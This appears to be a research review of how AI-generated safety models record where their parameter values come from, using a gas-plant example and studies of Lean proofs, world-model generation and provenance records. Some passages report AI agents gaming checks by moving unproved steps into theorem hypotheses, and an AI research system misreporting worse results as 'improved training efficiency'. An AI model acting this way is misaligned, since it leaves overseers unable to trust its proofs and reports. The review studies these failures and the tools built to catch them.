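The labels make a record much easier to review, because anyone can list the assumed values and question them. So a wrong label does more harm than a missing one. Suppose an AI system writes 0.02 from parametric memory, names the handbook as the source and marks the value as Direct, but the handbook's figure for that valve is 0.035. A reviewer who looks first at the assumed values would pass over this value.

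The protocol has 19 consistency rules, and none would catch the mistake. The rule on sources requires only that each reference to data match a row in the model's own table of data sources. The handbook has a row there, so the entry passes. Values marked as coming from the author are exempt. The protocol also comes with instructions for using a language model to fill in and check the tables, so the same kind of system could make the error and then approve it. In one test, a simulation of an aged-care home passed all 19 rules although the data behind it were unavailable.

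Mixed values are harder to label. An engineer might take 0.01 from the handbook and double it because the gas at this plant is corrosive. The 0.01 is Direct, the doubling is Assumed, and the 0.02 is Computed. If the record contains only the 0.02, readers can't see that it depends on the engineer's judgement. The record needs a separate entry for the factor of two, as it would for the weights and scores in the seabed example from Lundteigen and Rausand.

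The Assumed label is too broad for some purposes. It covers both guesses and values from the literature that the modeller didn't take from the data listed in the record. A reader would want to tell the two apart.

Even the worked example in *VISA* has an entry that a reviewer might question. The example describes a market in which vendors buy from one wholesaler, and it marks a wholesale price of exactly $100 as Direct, with a dataset of milk vendors' prices as the source. A single price taken from a dataset would usually be an average or a selection, and an average belongs under Estimated. The figure is probably an illustration.

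### Parameter tables in drug development

Drug companies have to defend their models' parameters to regulators. Quantitative systems pharmacology (QSP) uses mathematical models of a disease and a drug's effects on it, for example to choose a dose. In *Best Practices on QSP Model Reporting for Regulatory Use*, Zaph, Shtylla and colleagues (2026), most of them from drug companies, recommend a table that gives each parameter's value, unit, data source and biological meaning. American and European guidelines already require a source or scientific justification for every parameter in a related type of model, which tracks how a drug moves through the body.

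The kind of source matters, as well as whether it exists. A parameter may come from cells in a dish, from animals or from patients, or the modeller may have inferred it. Inferred values are easy to mislabel. A modeller might adjust a parameter until the simulation reproduces the results of a clinical trial, then name the trial as the source. A reader would not find the number in the trial report, because it also depends on the rest of the model. The entry should describe the fitting and name the trial as the source of the data used. Such a value would be Estimated in the *VISA* scheme.

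Zaph and colleagues would match the amount of documentation to how much depends on the model. A short report is enough when the model only supports existing clinical data, and a complete one is appropriate when the model is the main basis for a dose. They want every report to explore how the results change when the inputs vary. For the gas plant, an engineer could double each failure rate in turn and start by checking the sources of the rates that push the plant over its safety limit.

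Regulators can also demand missing material. Because they can refuse approval, they have some of the power that judges used to make lawyers produce the cases they had cited. Zaph and colleagues reviewed six drug applications that included such models and found that American reviewers had often asked for a table assessing the model when the company had left it out. Some companies also handed over their code only on request.

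This guidance sets out what modellers should report, but Zaph and colleagues do not test whether the sources in such tables support the values. The other works discussed here also do not measure how often an AI system that builds an epidemiological, health-economic or pharmacological model gives a sound source for its parameters. The reviewers in Donaldson's benchmark checked citations in short answers, and Parakeet's reviewers checked matches to a database.

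## AI-written formal models and proofs

Suppose the gas plant has two safety components, and a large gas release happens only if both fail in the same year. An AI system writes that each component fails with probability 0.01 a year, cites a study for the figure, and assumes the two fail independently. The probability that both fail is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is below the plant's limit of 0.001. A proof checker accepts the proof that the plant meets the limit.

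Suppose that nobody carried out the study and that each component's true failure probability is 0.05. The probability that both fail is then 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, two and a half times the limit. The proof is still valid, because it shows only what follows *if* each component fails with probability at most 0.01. That condition is false for this plant, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The figure doesn't have to be exact. Each component's failure probability could be as high as about 0.032 (the square root of 0.001) before the plant exceeded its limit, so the study could be wrong by a factor of three and the plant would still meet the limit.

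Independence is a second assumption and needs its own source. Without it, the 0.01 implies only that both components fail with probability at most 0.01, which is ten times the limit. Suppose a tenth of each component's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both. The shared cause alone then gives a probability of 0.001, and the remaining failures coincide with probability 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, so the plant exceeds its limit even though the 0.01 is correct. An AI system could easily fill in a provenance field for the 0.01 but not for independence, because independence appears in the model as a multiplication sign rather than a number.

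### Valid models that differ from the description

An AI system can also go wrong before any proof starts, by modelling the wrong situation. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 44 short scenarios in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. Ten were toy cases for testing the scoring, nine were simple games, 11 were open-ended situations, such as those involving scarce resources, and 14 were situations where local customs matter. Each language model had to turn a description into a formal game that lists the players, the possible states, each player's possible actions, the probability of each next state and what each player can observe.

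The results are clearest for the nine games, because the researchers had written a reference version of each. The five language models attempted every game three times, producing 135 formal games. Of these, 134 were mechanically valid, meaning they ran and were internally consistent, with probabilities that added up to one and no references to missing states.

The researchers then compared the structure of each generated game with the reference. Two equivalent games can use different names, so a program first paired up the players, states and actions. It followed both games for three moves and calculated three measures:

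- coverage, the share of the reference's structure that the generated game reproduces;
- precision, the share of the generated game's structure that the reference also has;
- F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

Suppose a reference game has 10 transitions between states, and the generated game has 30, of which 6 match. Coverage is 60%, precision is 20%, and F1 is 0.30. The real score also depends on probabilities and final states. An exact match scores 1.

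The mean F1 was 0.366, and only 28 of the 134 valid games matched the reference exactly.

| Model | Mean coverage | Mean precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.556 | 0.488 | 0.498 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.531 | 0.453 | 0.472 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.432 | 0.415 | 0.409 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.326 | 0.268 | 0.270 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.313 | 0.142 | 0.171 | 1 |

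Coverage was higher than precision for every model, so the models mostly added structure that the reference lacked. In one bidding game, the reference has two bid levels and the case explicitly rules out invented ones. Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four bid levels and 101 states. It passed the mechanical check. It also passed an automated checklist of what the game should and should not contain, as did all 135 games. In the open-ended situations, most of the models instead left out things they should have included.

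A low F1 does not always mean that a game is wrong. The invented bids are clearly mistakes, but a version that splits one state into two scores lower even if it is just as good. Average scores varied more between games than between language models, from 0.095 for one game to 0.634 for another, and Djaffal and colleagues think that some descriptions allow several reasonable versions. The 0.366 therefore measures how closely the models reproduced one person's version, which is a stricter test than whether they made a mistake.

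The researchers also tested whether any of six features of a game predicted low agreement. Only the share of transitions that involve chance was related to F1, with a correlation of −0.68 across nine games. With so few games, testing six unrelated features would produce a correlation this strong by luck about one time in four. If the relationship is real, agreement would probably also be low for models of equipment failure, which consist largely of chance events.

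In the scenarios about local customs, the researchers changed only the name of the country. For one workplace scenario, Llama wrote a model with 8 states when the country was India and 16 when it was the United States. The extra states can't have come from the description. They may have come from parametric memory, or arisen by chance, since each language model wrote only one version for each country.

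The study tests whether a formal model is faithful to a description. It does not test sourcing, because the descriptions supplied the situation and no language model had to find a failure rate in the literature or name its source. It does show that a formal model's structure needs a provenance field as much as its numbers do. An invented bid level is like a backup pump that appears in the plant model but in no drawing of the plant. A record with fields only for numbers would have nowhere to note that the pump has no source.

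### What happens to the sources in Agent2World

Most descriptions of real systems are incomplete, so an AI system has to get the missing facts elsewhere. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several agents. A research agent lists the gaps in a description, searches the web and writes a report. A developer agent turns the description and the report into a working simulator. Two testing agents run the code and report faults, and the developer agent revises the code.

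The research agent's instructions require it to treat a missing source as a gap, like a missing unit or value. For every important gap, the agent must find at least two credible sources. For each page it opens, it must log the title, publisher, version, address, publication date, access date, three key facts and a confidence level. It must also cite a source for every claim about standard practice.

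The two research reports printed in the paper don't meet these requirements. One describes a grid game in which a player walks around a cliff, and the other describes a simulated robot arm. Neither includes any links. The report on the grid game refers only to the official documentation and a textbook. It gives 1 June 2024 as the date the documentation was accessed and 1 January 2025 as the date of the documentation itself, so at least one of those dates is wrong. The report on the robot arm leaves out the evidence summary.

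The agent may have kept a fuller log, but the log would not reach the finished model. According to the paper's pseudocode, the developer agent receives the research report only in the first round and gets test feedback instead in later rounds. It has to return a file of code, and its instructions don't require it to give sources. In the printed code for a simulator of a four-legged robot, the three damping constants that slow the joints and the body are all 0.1. The task description doesn't mention damping, and the code comments don't explain the choice, so a reader can't tell whether the research agent found these values or the developer agent picked a round number.

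The simulators do seem to retain the facts the research agent found, but they contain no record of where those facts came from. Hu and colleagues scored the simulators by how well a planning program performed with them, on a scale where 0 is acting at random and 1 is planning with the real environment. The research step makes the simulators more useful, since removing the agent lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.44 in environments where the player chooses from a fixed list of actions.

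If the same system modelled the gas plant, the research agent might find the right handbook, but the finished model would contain only "0.02", with no source. An AI system later asked to fill in the provenance fields would probably produce post-rationalised citations, because it would have to search for sources that agree with numbers already in the code. To prevent this, the developer agent would have to write the source next to each value when it first enters the value.

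### What Lean's axiom report lists

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small part of it, the kernel, checks every step. A modeller can put the 0.01 into Lean in at least three ways, which look very different to an auditor.

| Form | What the modeller writes | Does the axiom report list it? |
|---|---|---|
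| Axiom | Each component fails with probability at most 0.01 (accepted without proof) | Yes, by name |
| Hypothesis | *If* each component fails with probability at most 0.01, then ... | No |
| Definition | The failure probability in this model is 0.01 | No |

The command `#print axioms` produces the axiom report. Lean's *Axioms* explains that the report lists every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. An ordinary mathematical proof uses at most three axioms, all standard parts of Lean's logic. If the author left a gap in the proof, the report includes an entry called `sorryAx`. Any other entry generally means that someone added an assumption, though a few record trust in Lean's own software.

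A theorem's hypotheses don't appear in its axiom report, because the theorem holds whether or not they are true. "If the probability is at most 0.01, the plant meets its limit" is true even of a plant where the probability is 0.05. A safety theorem with 200 hypotheses, each with a fabricated citation, can therefore have the same clean axiom report as a theorem with no hypotheses. To find the assumptions, someone has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses.

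Lean doesn't check any of these assumptions against a source. A modeller can name an axiom after a handbook or put a full citation in a comment beside it, and the kernel will accept the proof whether or not the handbook exists. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* similarly explains that Lean can establish that a theorem's statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended.

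Conflicting sources can also make axioms inconsistent. Suppose one AI agent adds an axiom that a valve's failure rate is 0.02, and another, using a different handbook, adds one that the same rate is 0.035. Together the axioms imply that 0.02 equals 0.035. Anything follows from a false statement, so Lean would then accept a proof that the plant is safe, or that it isn't. Lean can't check whether new axioms are consistent. If the agents had instead entered both rates as hypotheses of one theorem, the theorem would be true but couldn't apply to any plant, and its axiom report would show no problem.

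AI agents have a reason to use hypotheses in this way, because assuming a difficult step is easier than proving it. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* how agents moved unproved steps into the hypotheses of their theorems. This lowered the count of unfinished proofs although the steps remained unproved, so people had to check the final theorem for hypotheses that didn't belong. An agent that can't prove the gas plant's limit might similarly add the hypothesis that the two components never fail together.

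Lean has a tool, comparator, that would prevent this. The Language Reference recommends it for any proof that might be misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A person first writes the theorem in a trusted file without a proof. Comparator then accepts an AI system's proof only if it proves exactly that theorem and uses only permitted axioms, so the AI system could not add a hypothesis or change 0.01 to 0.001. But if the engineer copied the 0.01 from a fabricated study into the trusted file, comparator would still accept a proof of the theorem with the wrong number.

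Someone therefore still has to read the theorem and its definitions. Like ARIA, Chow, Liao and Qin (2026) expect AI systems to write far more proofs than people can review. In *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, they reserve human attention for the theorem and definitions. This is a realistic amount of reading, because the 200 assumptions behind a safety proof would fit on a few pages even if the proof ran to many thousands of lines.

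### Linking formal statements to a paper

Two recent programs connect Lean code to the text it is supposed to formalise. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) helps researchers turn their own papers into Lean. One agent splits a paper into definitions, assumptions, its own results and results cited from elsewhere, and another then reviews each item. For a cited result, the second agent does a support check. It downloads the source, or asks the author for a copy, and reports any place where the paper relies on the citation for more than the source states.

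When the Lean code is finished, the program shows each hypothesis of a theorem beside the assumption in the paper that it formalises. If a hypothesis is only implicit in the paper, the program marks it as not in the paper's text. A marked hypothesis is not necessarily a mistake, since some are background that any reader would take for granted. Readers can judge the marked hypotheses without comparing the whole theorem with the whole paper. In a plant model, the same mark could identify an independence hypothesis that is missing from the cited study.

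The main case study is a statistics paper about the effects of a treatment in extreme conditions. *PaperFormalizer* produced Lean proofs of revised versions of all seven results, using only the standard axioms. One proof also depends on a rate of convergence from another research group's paper. That rate is an explicit assumption in the Lean code, so it doesn't appear in the axiom report. *PaperFormalizer*'s own report is meant to list such assumptions.

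The review also found assumptions that the paper needed but didn't state. Five of the seven results were wrong as printed. For one formula, the reviewing agent built an example that met every stated condition, but the formula gave 3/2 when the true effect was 3/4. The proof relied on a stronger condition than the paper stated. The program's developers wrote this paper themselves, so even authors can be unaware of what their results assume.

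The evaluation covers three papers, all written by the developers, and does not measure the support check's accuracy. The check also uses language models, whose judgments about whether a source supports a claim differ from people's fairly often.

Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, start from a finished paper and a collection of Lean code, and ask which of the paper's results the code covers. Their program, LeanTrail, retrieves up to 20 likely matches from the Lean code for each definition or theorem in the paper, along with any that the project's own plan links to it. A language model judges whether any of them makes the same claim. A separate program checks mechanically whether the proof is complete. Each item then gets one of five labels:

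- Formalized: the Lean statement is equivalent and its proof is complete.
- Statement only: the Lean statement is equivalent, but its proof is incomplete or its status is unknown.
- Partial: the closest match differs in some way that matters.
- Blueprint only: an equivalent statement appears in the project's written plan but not in the code.
- Missing: there is no match.

The language model never receives the result of the proof check, so it can't make an unproved statement look proved, though it can still misinterpret what a statement means.

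In one of the partial matches, the paper's theorem requires a single constant that works in every case, while the Lean version allows a different constant for each case, which is a much weaker claim. A plant model could contain a similar mistake if a handbook gave the average failure rate for a type of valve and the model treated it as an upper limit for every valve of that type.

Venturim and colleagues tested LeanTrail on 98 items from three projects, whose labels two people had agreed on. It gave the right label to 91.8% of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. A program that always answered "Missing" would have scored 51%, because that was the right label for about half of the items.

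The two language models made different kinds of error. With Gemini, 17.9% of the "Formalized" labels were wrong, although this was only about four labels over three runs. GPT-6 Sol gave no wrong "Formalized" labels, but it applied the label to only 52.4% of the items that should have had it. GPT-6 Sol's errors are better for a safety record, because an engineer can resolve a false alarm with some extra reading, while a false pass could leave the plant over its limit. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm every "Formalized" label before relying on it.

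### Why a failure rate is harder to link than a theorem

Both programs have an advantage over a checker of engineering data, because a mathematical paper is supposed to contain the whole claim. A theorem states the conditions under which it holds, and anyone who uses it in Lean has to prove those conditions or assume them explicitly. A row in a handbook gives a number for a type of valve, but the conditions behind that number, such as the maintenance schedule, may be in another chapter or in no document. If the conditions weren't written down, a program can't compare them with a model's assumptions.

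When a citation fails, mathematicians can also prove the result themselves. If the author agrees, *PaperFormalizer* formalises and proves a cited result, and the paper then uses the proof in place of the assumption. The theorem no longer depends on whether the cited paper was correct, or even whether it existed. A false result may also have a counterexample, like the one with 3/2 and 3/4.

Nobody can prove or refute a valve's failure rate by reasoning. If the citation for the 0.01 is fabricated, the only remedies are to find another source or collect data. The two programs could still help with a plant model by showing which sentence or table row each formal assumption goes with, but they would not show whether the row is right for this plant.

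### Testing against data instead of sources

An engineer can ignore the provenance fields and test the model by comparing its output with what happens at real plants. Where enough data exist, this is a better test than any citation check, and it can even reveal a wrong number in the handbook. One could therefore argue that sources don't matter if the model makes correct predictions.

The benchmark that Hu and colleagues used for their simulators compares each one with the real environment, which is another program and can supply as many observations as anyone wants. A prediction earns a third of a point each for getting the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended right. The *Agent2World* simulators scored 92% on average in environments with a fixed list of actions, but only 36% in those with continuous movement. A simulator could get 33% just by predicting correctly whether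 the episode has ended.

Such a test finds faults that a citation check would miss. In the printed simulator of the four-legged robot, leg movement has no effect on the body's speed, so the robot could not walk even if every damping constant had an excellent source.

As with the valves, a company with enough safety components can check the rate of single failures against its own maintenance records. Over ten years, 100 components should produce about 10 failures if the rate is 0.01 and about 50 if it is 0.05. The records then become the source, so the provenance field should name them. Someone should also check that they cover the right components and include every failure.

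The approach fails for the event the plant most needs to prevent. If both components fail together with probability 0.0001 a year, a single plant would have one such failure about every 10,000 years on average. If the true rate is *r* per year, the chance of no joint failures in *n* years of plant operation is about e^(−*rn*). To rule out a rate of 0.001 with 95% confidence, that chance must be below 0.05 when *r* = 0.001, which takes about 3,000 plant-years without a joint failure, or 300 years at ten plants.

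A shorter record provides very little evidence. Suppose ten plants run for ten years and none has a joint failure. The chance of that is 99% if the rate is 0.0001 and 78% if it is 0.0025, so the clean record multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by only about 1.27. An engineer who started with even odds would then be 56% confident that the plants are within the limit.

A formal model helps here by breaking a rare event into more common ones. One company sees too few joint failures to estimate their rate, but it can count single failures and multiply their rates. This is valid only if the failures are independent, and the company can't establish that by counting single failures. An engineer can inspect the plant for shared power supplies and check whether the same crew maintains both components. But estimating how often a shared cause disables both requires records pooled from many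 plants, like those behind the common-cause table in the SINTEF handbook, so the model still depends on a citation for that number.

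## Proposals for provenance records that can be checked

Since a safety model can't avoid citations altogether, its auditors need records they can check without repeating the AI system's work. Researchers have published several designs for such records since 2025. Most are for research reports or office work rather than engineering models, but nearly everything in them would also work for recording the source of a valve's failure rate.

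### Links from claims to evidence

*From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes storing a research report as a graph. The graph contains the sources, each with an excerpt and the time of retrieval; the reasoning steps, each with the name of the model that took it; and the claims in the report. Labelled links show whether one item supports or contradicts another. Four measures then describe how easy the report is to audit:

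- provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source / all claims
- provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations
- contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports / all such conflicts
- audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to check one claim

Contradiction transparency is the most unusual of these, because most audits compare one claim with one source. A system's score would fall if it retrieved handbooks that gave 0.02 and 0.035 for the same valve and reported only 0.02. But the measure covers only sources the system retrieved, so a system that searched only for sources that agreed could still score well.

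The proposal includes one constructed example but no test of a working system. It also relies on a model to write down the reasoning steps, which the model could make up afterwards. The proposal's own reference list shows why people need such records. Two entries have the same preprint identifier but different titles and authors. One matches the *ResearchRubrics* benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, so the other is probably wrong. Software that only looked up the identifier would accept both.

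Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built and tested a system of this kind. Their program, XCIENTIST, proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. It draws on a graph of about 50,000 computer science papers that stores a word-for-word passage with most of its textual evidence. The researchers compared it with three other AI research systems on three computing tasks. They checked whether cited sources supported the ideas, whether the code matched the described design, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. An AI model with web access then searched more widely for evidence on every claim that this first audit couldn't settle.

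| | XCIENTIST | Three other systems together |
|---|---|---|
| Links audited | 362 | 344 |
| Confirmed mismatches at first | 3 | 14 |
| Unverifiable at first | 26 (7%) | 172 (50%) |
| ... of which the wider search found support for | 22 | 113 |
| ... of which the wider search found a mismatch in | 1 | 34 |
| ... of which remained unverifiable | 3 | 25 |

In the three other systems, most of the unverifiable claims turned out sound. But 20% of them were mismatches, compared with 8% of the claims that the first audit could settle. An auditor therefore has some reason to start with the unverifiable entries.

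The counts are approximate, since people who reviewed 20 of the records kept only 14 of the automated labels. Wang and colleagues were also auditing their own system, and each system made different claims. The comparison also can't show which part of XCIENTIST caused the difference.

### Records that software writes as it runs

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV vocabulary to cover AI agents. A programmer marks the functions that an agent may call, and the software records each call's inputs and outputs, along with the prompts and the model's responses. The record therefore doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did.

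They designed it for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model helps choose the settings for each layer and one bad choice can affect every later layer. The live connection to the printer wasn't finished, so they used a workflow that imitates it. They demonstrated five queries, such as where a wrong value came from and which later results used it, but reported no error rates. In the gas plant, an engineer who learned that the 0.02 was wrong could use such a query to list every result that depends on it. Like ARIA's planned database, the record would not show whether the handbook supports the value.

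*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested a similar record-keeping layer called MATRIX on small, invented office tasks. In one test, a model had to choose an action under company policy in five scenarios, three times each. With ordinary retrieval, it chose the right action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited documents that had no authority over the decision, such as an exception for internal tools. With MATRIX, it was right every time and cited no such documents. A variant of MATRIX that checked every case, including the harmless ones, cited such documents twice.

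Salas also changed a privacy policy after a model had completed six tasks. MATRIX had recorded which tasks depended on the policy, so it repeated only one. A system without that record repeated all six as a precaution. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the other system repeated 18. A similar record would let a plant model redo only the work that depends on a handbook figure when the publisher revises it.

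MATRIX has a rule for deciding whether a case file contains all the documents that a decision needs. The rule raised no false alarms in 120 runs on Salas's own cases, but it failed badly on 30 files that separate AI agents had prepared. It rejected all 30, although seven were complete. After an attempted repair, it accepted only 3 of 20 complete files. A company that writes rules for provenance entries should therefore test them on entries written by people who did not help write the rules.

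### Excerpts that open in the source

A quotation is much easier to check if the reader can see what surrounds it. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for exploring formal arguments, such as those in a lawsuit over who owned a baseball. A language model answers the user's questions from a set of documents. Before showing an answer, the server checks that every cited document is in the set and that every quotation appears word for word in the passages it gave the model. If the answer fails, the model tries once more, and if that fails too, the user sees only a short notice. The user can open each verified excerpt at its place in the document.

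Clicking the valve's 0.02 figure could open the handbook at the right row, with the table heading and footnotes in view. An engineer would see at once whether the table covered only subsea valves.

The tool also keeps documents separate from formal reasoning. The model can translate a plain-English statement into a formal rule, but the rule takes effect only if the user accepts it after seeing both forms. A conventional program then works out what follows from the accepted rules. Bowers and colleagues allow a language model into the service only if it passes every case in their test suite on every repetition. They have not measured whether the tool helps readers find more errors.

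A genuine quotation can still mislead. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, a research assistant that a group can run on its own computers. When Munin reads a document to answer a question, it must quote the sentence that supports its answer or report that it found none. In about 9% of its positive answers, it quoted a real sentence but misread it.

### The parts of a checkable record

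Taken together, the proposals suggest six parts for a provenance entry.

| Part | For the valve | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier that software looks up | The handbook's ISBN, which returns its title and authors | Fabricated sources and wrong details |
| Stored copy or hash | The file that the AI system read | Dead links and later editions |
| Exact passage | The table row with its heading and footnotes | Vague citations, and misattributed ones that a reader can spot |
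| Retrieval log written by the system | When the software opened the handbook, and what else it opened | Invented searches, hidden disagreement and some post-rationalised citations |
| Separate support judgement | An engineer's note that the row covers this valve in gas service | Misattributed citations |
| "No source found" as a permitted answer | A plain statement that 0.02 is a guess | Pressure to fabricate |

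Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the details of 931 real papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. They then had a program fetch the official record for each paper and told the model to revise its entry. This raised the share to 78.3% and made very few entries worse. But it corrected only 2 of the 14 entries in which the model had described the wrong paper.

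Fischer and colleagues consider a real identifier for the wrong paper the worst case, because the system then reads and quotes that paper accurately and nothing looks wrong. To prevent this, they let the model request a paper by title, so it doesn't need to make up an identifier. Munin also flags any identifier that appears in neither the user's question nor an earlier search result.

**Copies and hashes.** A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. An auditor can use it to confirm that two people have the same edition, even if the publisher's licence forbids sharing the file. Hashes are less useful when a publisher stamps each download with the buyer's name, because they differ even though the contents match. A stored copy avoids this problem. Hirsch and colleagues avoided paywalls and failed downloads by checking citations against the documents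 in each agent's log rather than downloading the pages again.

**Exact passages.** Munin also safeguards numbers when it extracts a table, by sending the full table straight to the programs that need it and giving the main model a pointer to the data and a five-row preview. Software could similarly copy the 0.02 from the handbook's table into a plant model's code, so that no language model retyped it.

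**Retrieval logs.** In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs a model's searches signs a receipt for each one with a key the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge a receipt for a search that never happened. On 1,800 artificial examples, the system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 78.4% of invented sources, with false alarms on 4% of the clean examples. The overall detection rate of 91% is hard to reconcile with the 87% average across the six types of error, which are equally common in the test.

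A log has to be complete as well as genuine. When Fischer and colleagues first measured how well passages supported Munin's answers, their log left out the passages from some of its tools, and Munin seemed no better than simple retrieval in three separate runs. With the full log, its support rate was about twice as high on two of the three models. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) addresses omissions by requiring a committed set of records alongside the evidence for each claim, so an auditor can see what is missing, such as handbooks the AI system opened but didn't cite.

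The log's timestamps can also expose some post-rationalised citations. If 0.02 was in the draft before the software first opened the handbook, the value didn't come from that reading. If the software opened the handbook first, the model may still have taken the value from memory, so that order is only weak evidence that the handbook was the source.

**Support judgements.** *MagTrace* (2026) measured how often real papers contradict the claims they are cited for. Models answered questions about magnetic materials and cited papers for their answers. Without search, 17% (21 of 122) of the abstracts that a judge could read contradicted the claim. With search, 5% to 7% did.

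**"No source found".** Fischer and colleagues cite a study by Machcha and colleagues in which an explicit option to abstain helped far more than a larger model or a cleverer prompt. In their own test, they removed the source papers for questions that Munin had answered correctly. Munin then declined to answer about nine in ten of those questions with two of its language models and eight in ten with the third. They also recommend writing "unknown" in an empty field, because a model may take a blank to mean the field doesn't apply.

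### What the six parts leave open

An entry with all six parts can still contain a wrong number, because the handbook may be wrong. Basu makes the same point about receipts, which remain valid when a tool returns bad data. The system may also have missed the best source, and a log of its searches would not show this. The origin of a value remains uncertain even after a support check.

The most serious gap is probably an assumption missing from the record, such as an unstated assumption that two failures are independent. Someone first has to list the assumptions from both the formal code and the prose, and label the values that an engineer calculated or chose.

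### How many sources to check

Suppose, for illustration, that a model of a large plant has 2,000 sourced assumptions, and that 1% of the sources, or 20, are fabricated or don't support their values. An engineer who checked 60 entries at random would miss all 20 about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰).

If a share *p* of the sources is bad, the chance that *n* random checks all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean checks, the engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this chance less than 5%, so the upper limit on *p* is roughly 3/*n*. The times below assume ten minutes per check, as the students who labelled sentences for Hirsch and colleagues needed.

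| Random checks, all clean | Upper limit on bad sources | Bad sources that could be among the 2,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 97 | 10 hours |
| 150 | 2.0% | about 40 | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 20 | 50 hours |

If 1% of the sources are bad, the engineer who checks 300 of them will find at least one bad source about 95% of the time. Finding exactly one raises the limit to about 1.6%. A record with only two bad sources would pass about 72% of the time, leaving both in the model.

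The limits also depend on the engineer recognising every bad source. If the engineer overlooked one in five, 300 clean checks would give a limit of about 1.25% instead of 1%. When a check finds a fabrication, the engineer should next read the other entries from the same AI session, because Sakai and colleagues found that fabricated references tend to occur together.

### Checking the most important assumptions first

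Some assumptions matter more to a safety proof than others. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 assumptions are so important that a wrong value for any one of them could push the plant over its limit. A random sample of 60 would include only about one of them on average. Reading the sources for all 40 would take less than seven hours.

An engineer who looks for these assumptions by changing one value at a time can miss dangerous combinations. In the earlier example with two safety components, raising one failure probability from 0.01 to 0.05 makes the probability that both fail 0.0005, which is within the limit of 0.001. Neither value looks critical, but the plant is over its limit if both are really 0.05. One bad source could easily cause this if both values came from it, so the engineer should also try changing all the values from the same source at once.

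The list of critical assumptions also comes from the model that the engineer is auditing. If the model leaves out a shared power supply, the engineer has no value to change, so the power supply won't be on the list. An engineer who checks only this list learns nothing about the other 1,960 sources. One compromise is to check all 40 critical assumptions and a random 60 of the rest, which would take about 17 hours. This recommendation is based on arithmetic, because none of the proposals compares ways of choosing what to check.

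### Costs and objections

The proposals give little evidence on how much expert time a better record would save. *From Fluent to Verifiable* defines audit effort but doesn't measure it for any system, and Salas didn't measure human review time. In the policy test, MATRIX used more computing than ordinary retrieval, with 36 model calls compared with 30. The variant that checked every case used 41.

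*From Fluent to Verifiable* argues that a log records what a program did but not which evidence supports which claim. Some practitioners still think that ordinary logs are enough and much cheaper. The paper's example is an AI research system that set out to reduce computing costs, raised them instead, and reported "improved training efficiency" because accuracy had gone up. Outside evaluators had the logs but still needed hours to work out what had happened. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the audit by Wang and colleagues, in which half of the other systems' claims were unverifiable at first.

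Paywalls make provenance records harder to check. When Rao and Callison-Burch used software to look up papers' official records, they retrieved 96.7% for quantum computing but only 49.4% for medicine, largely because of paywalls. Engineering handbooks may well be as hard to access, though none of these studies tested that. A company can keep licensed copies for its own staff, as Munin does for a research group, but an outside auditor may have to buy the handbook or visit the company to read it.

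A checker may also repeat the builder's mistakes. In all three runs of another of Salas's tests, a model reviewed its own plan correctly, then accepted a claim that a task was complete although the required evidence was missing. *From Fluent to Verifiable* points out that AI reviewers often work from the same evidence as the AI writer, so they can confirm that a report is consistent without noticing that its sources are poor. Conventional software doesn't remove the risk. In a later test of MATRIX, a bug let it approve two of three deliberately deceptive cases. A fresh search that doesn't mention the 0.02 would be a more independent check.

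Finally, reviewers may check a record less carefully if it looks complete. Basu warns that verification labels can create a "false sense of security", but did not test this. A company could test it by planting false sources in its records, showing the verification labels to only half of its reviewers, and comparing how many false sources each group finds.
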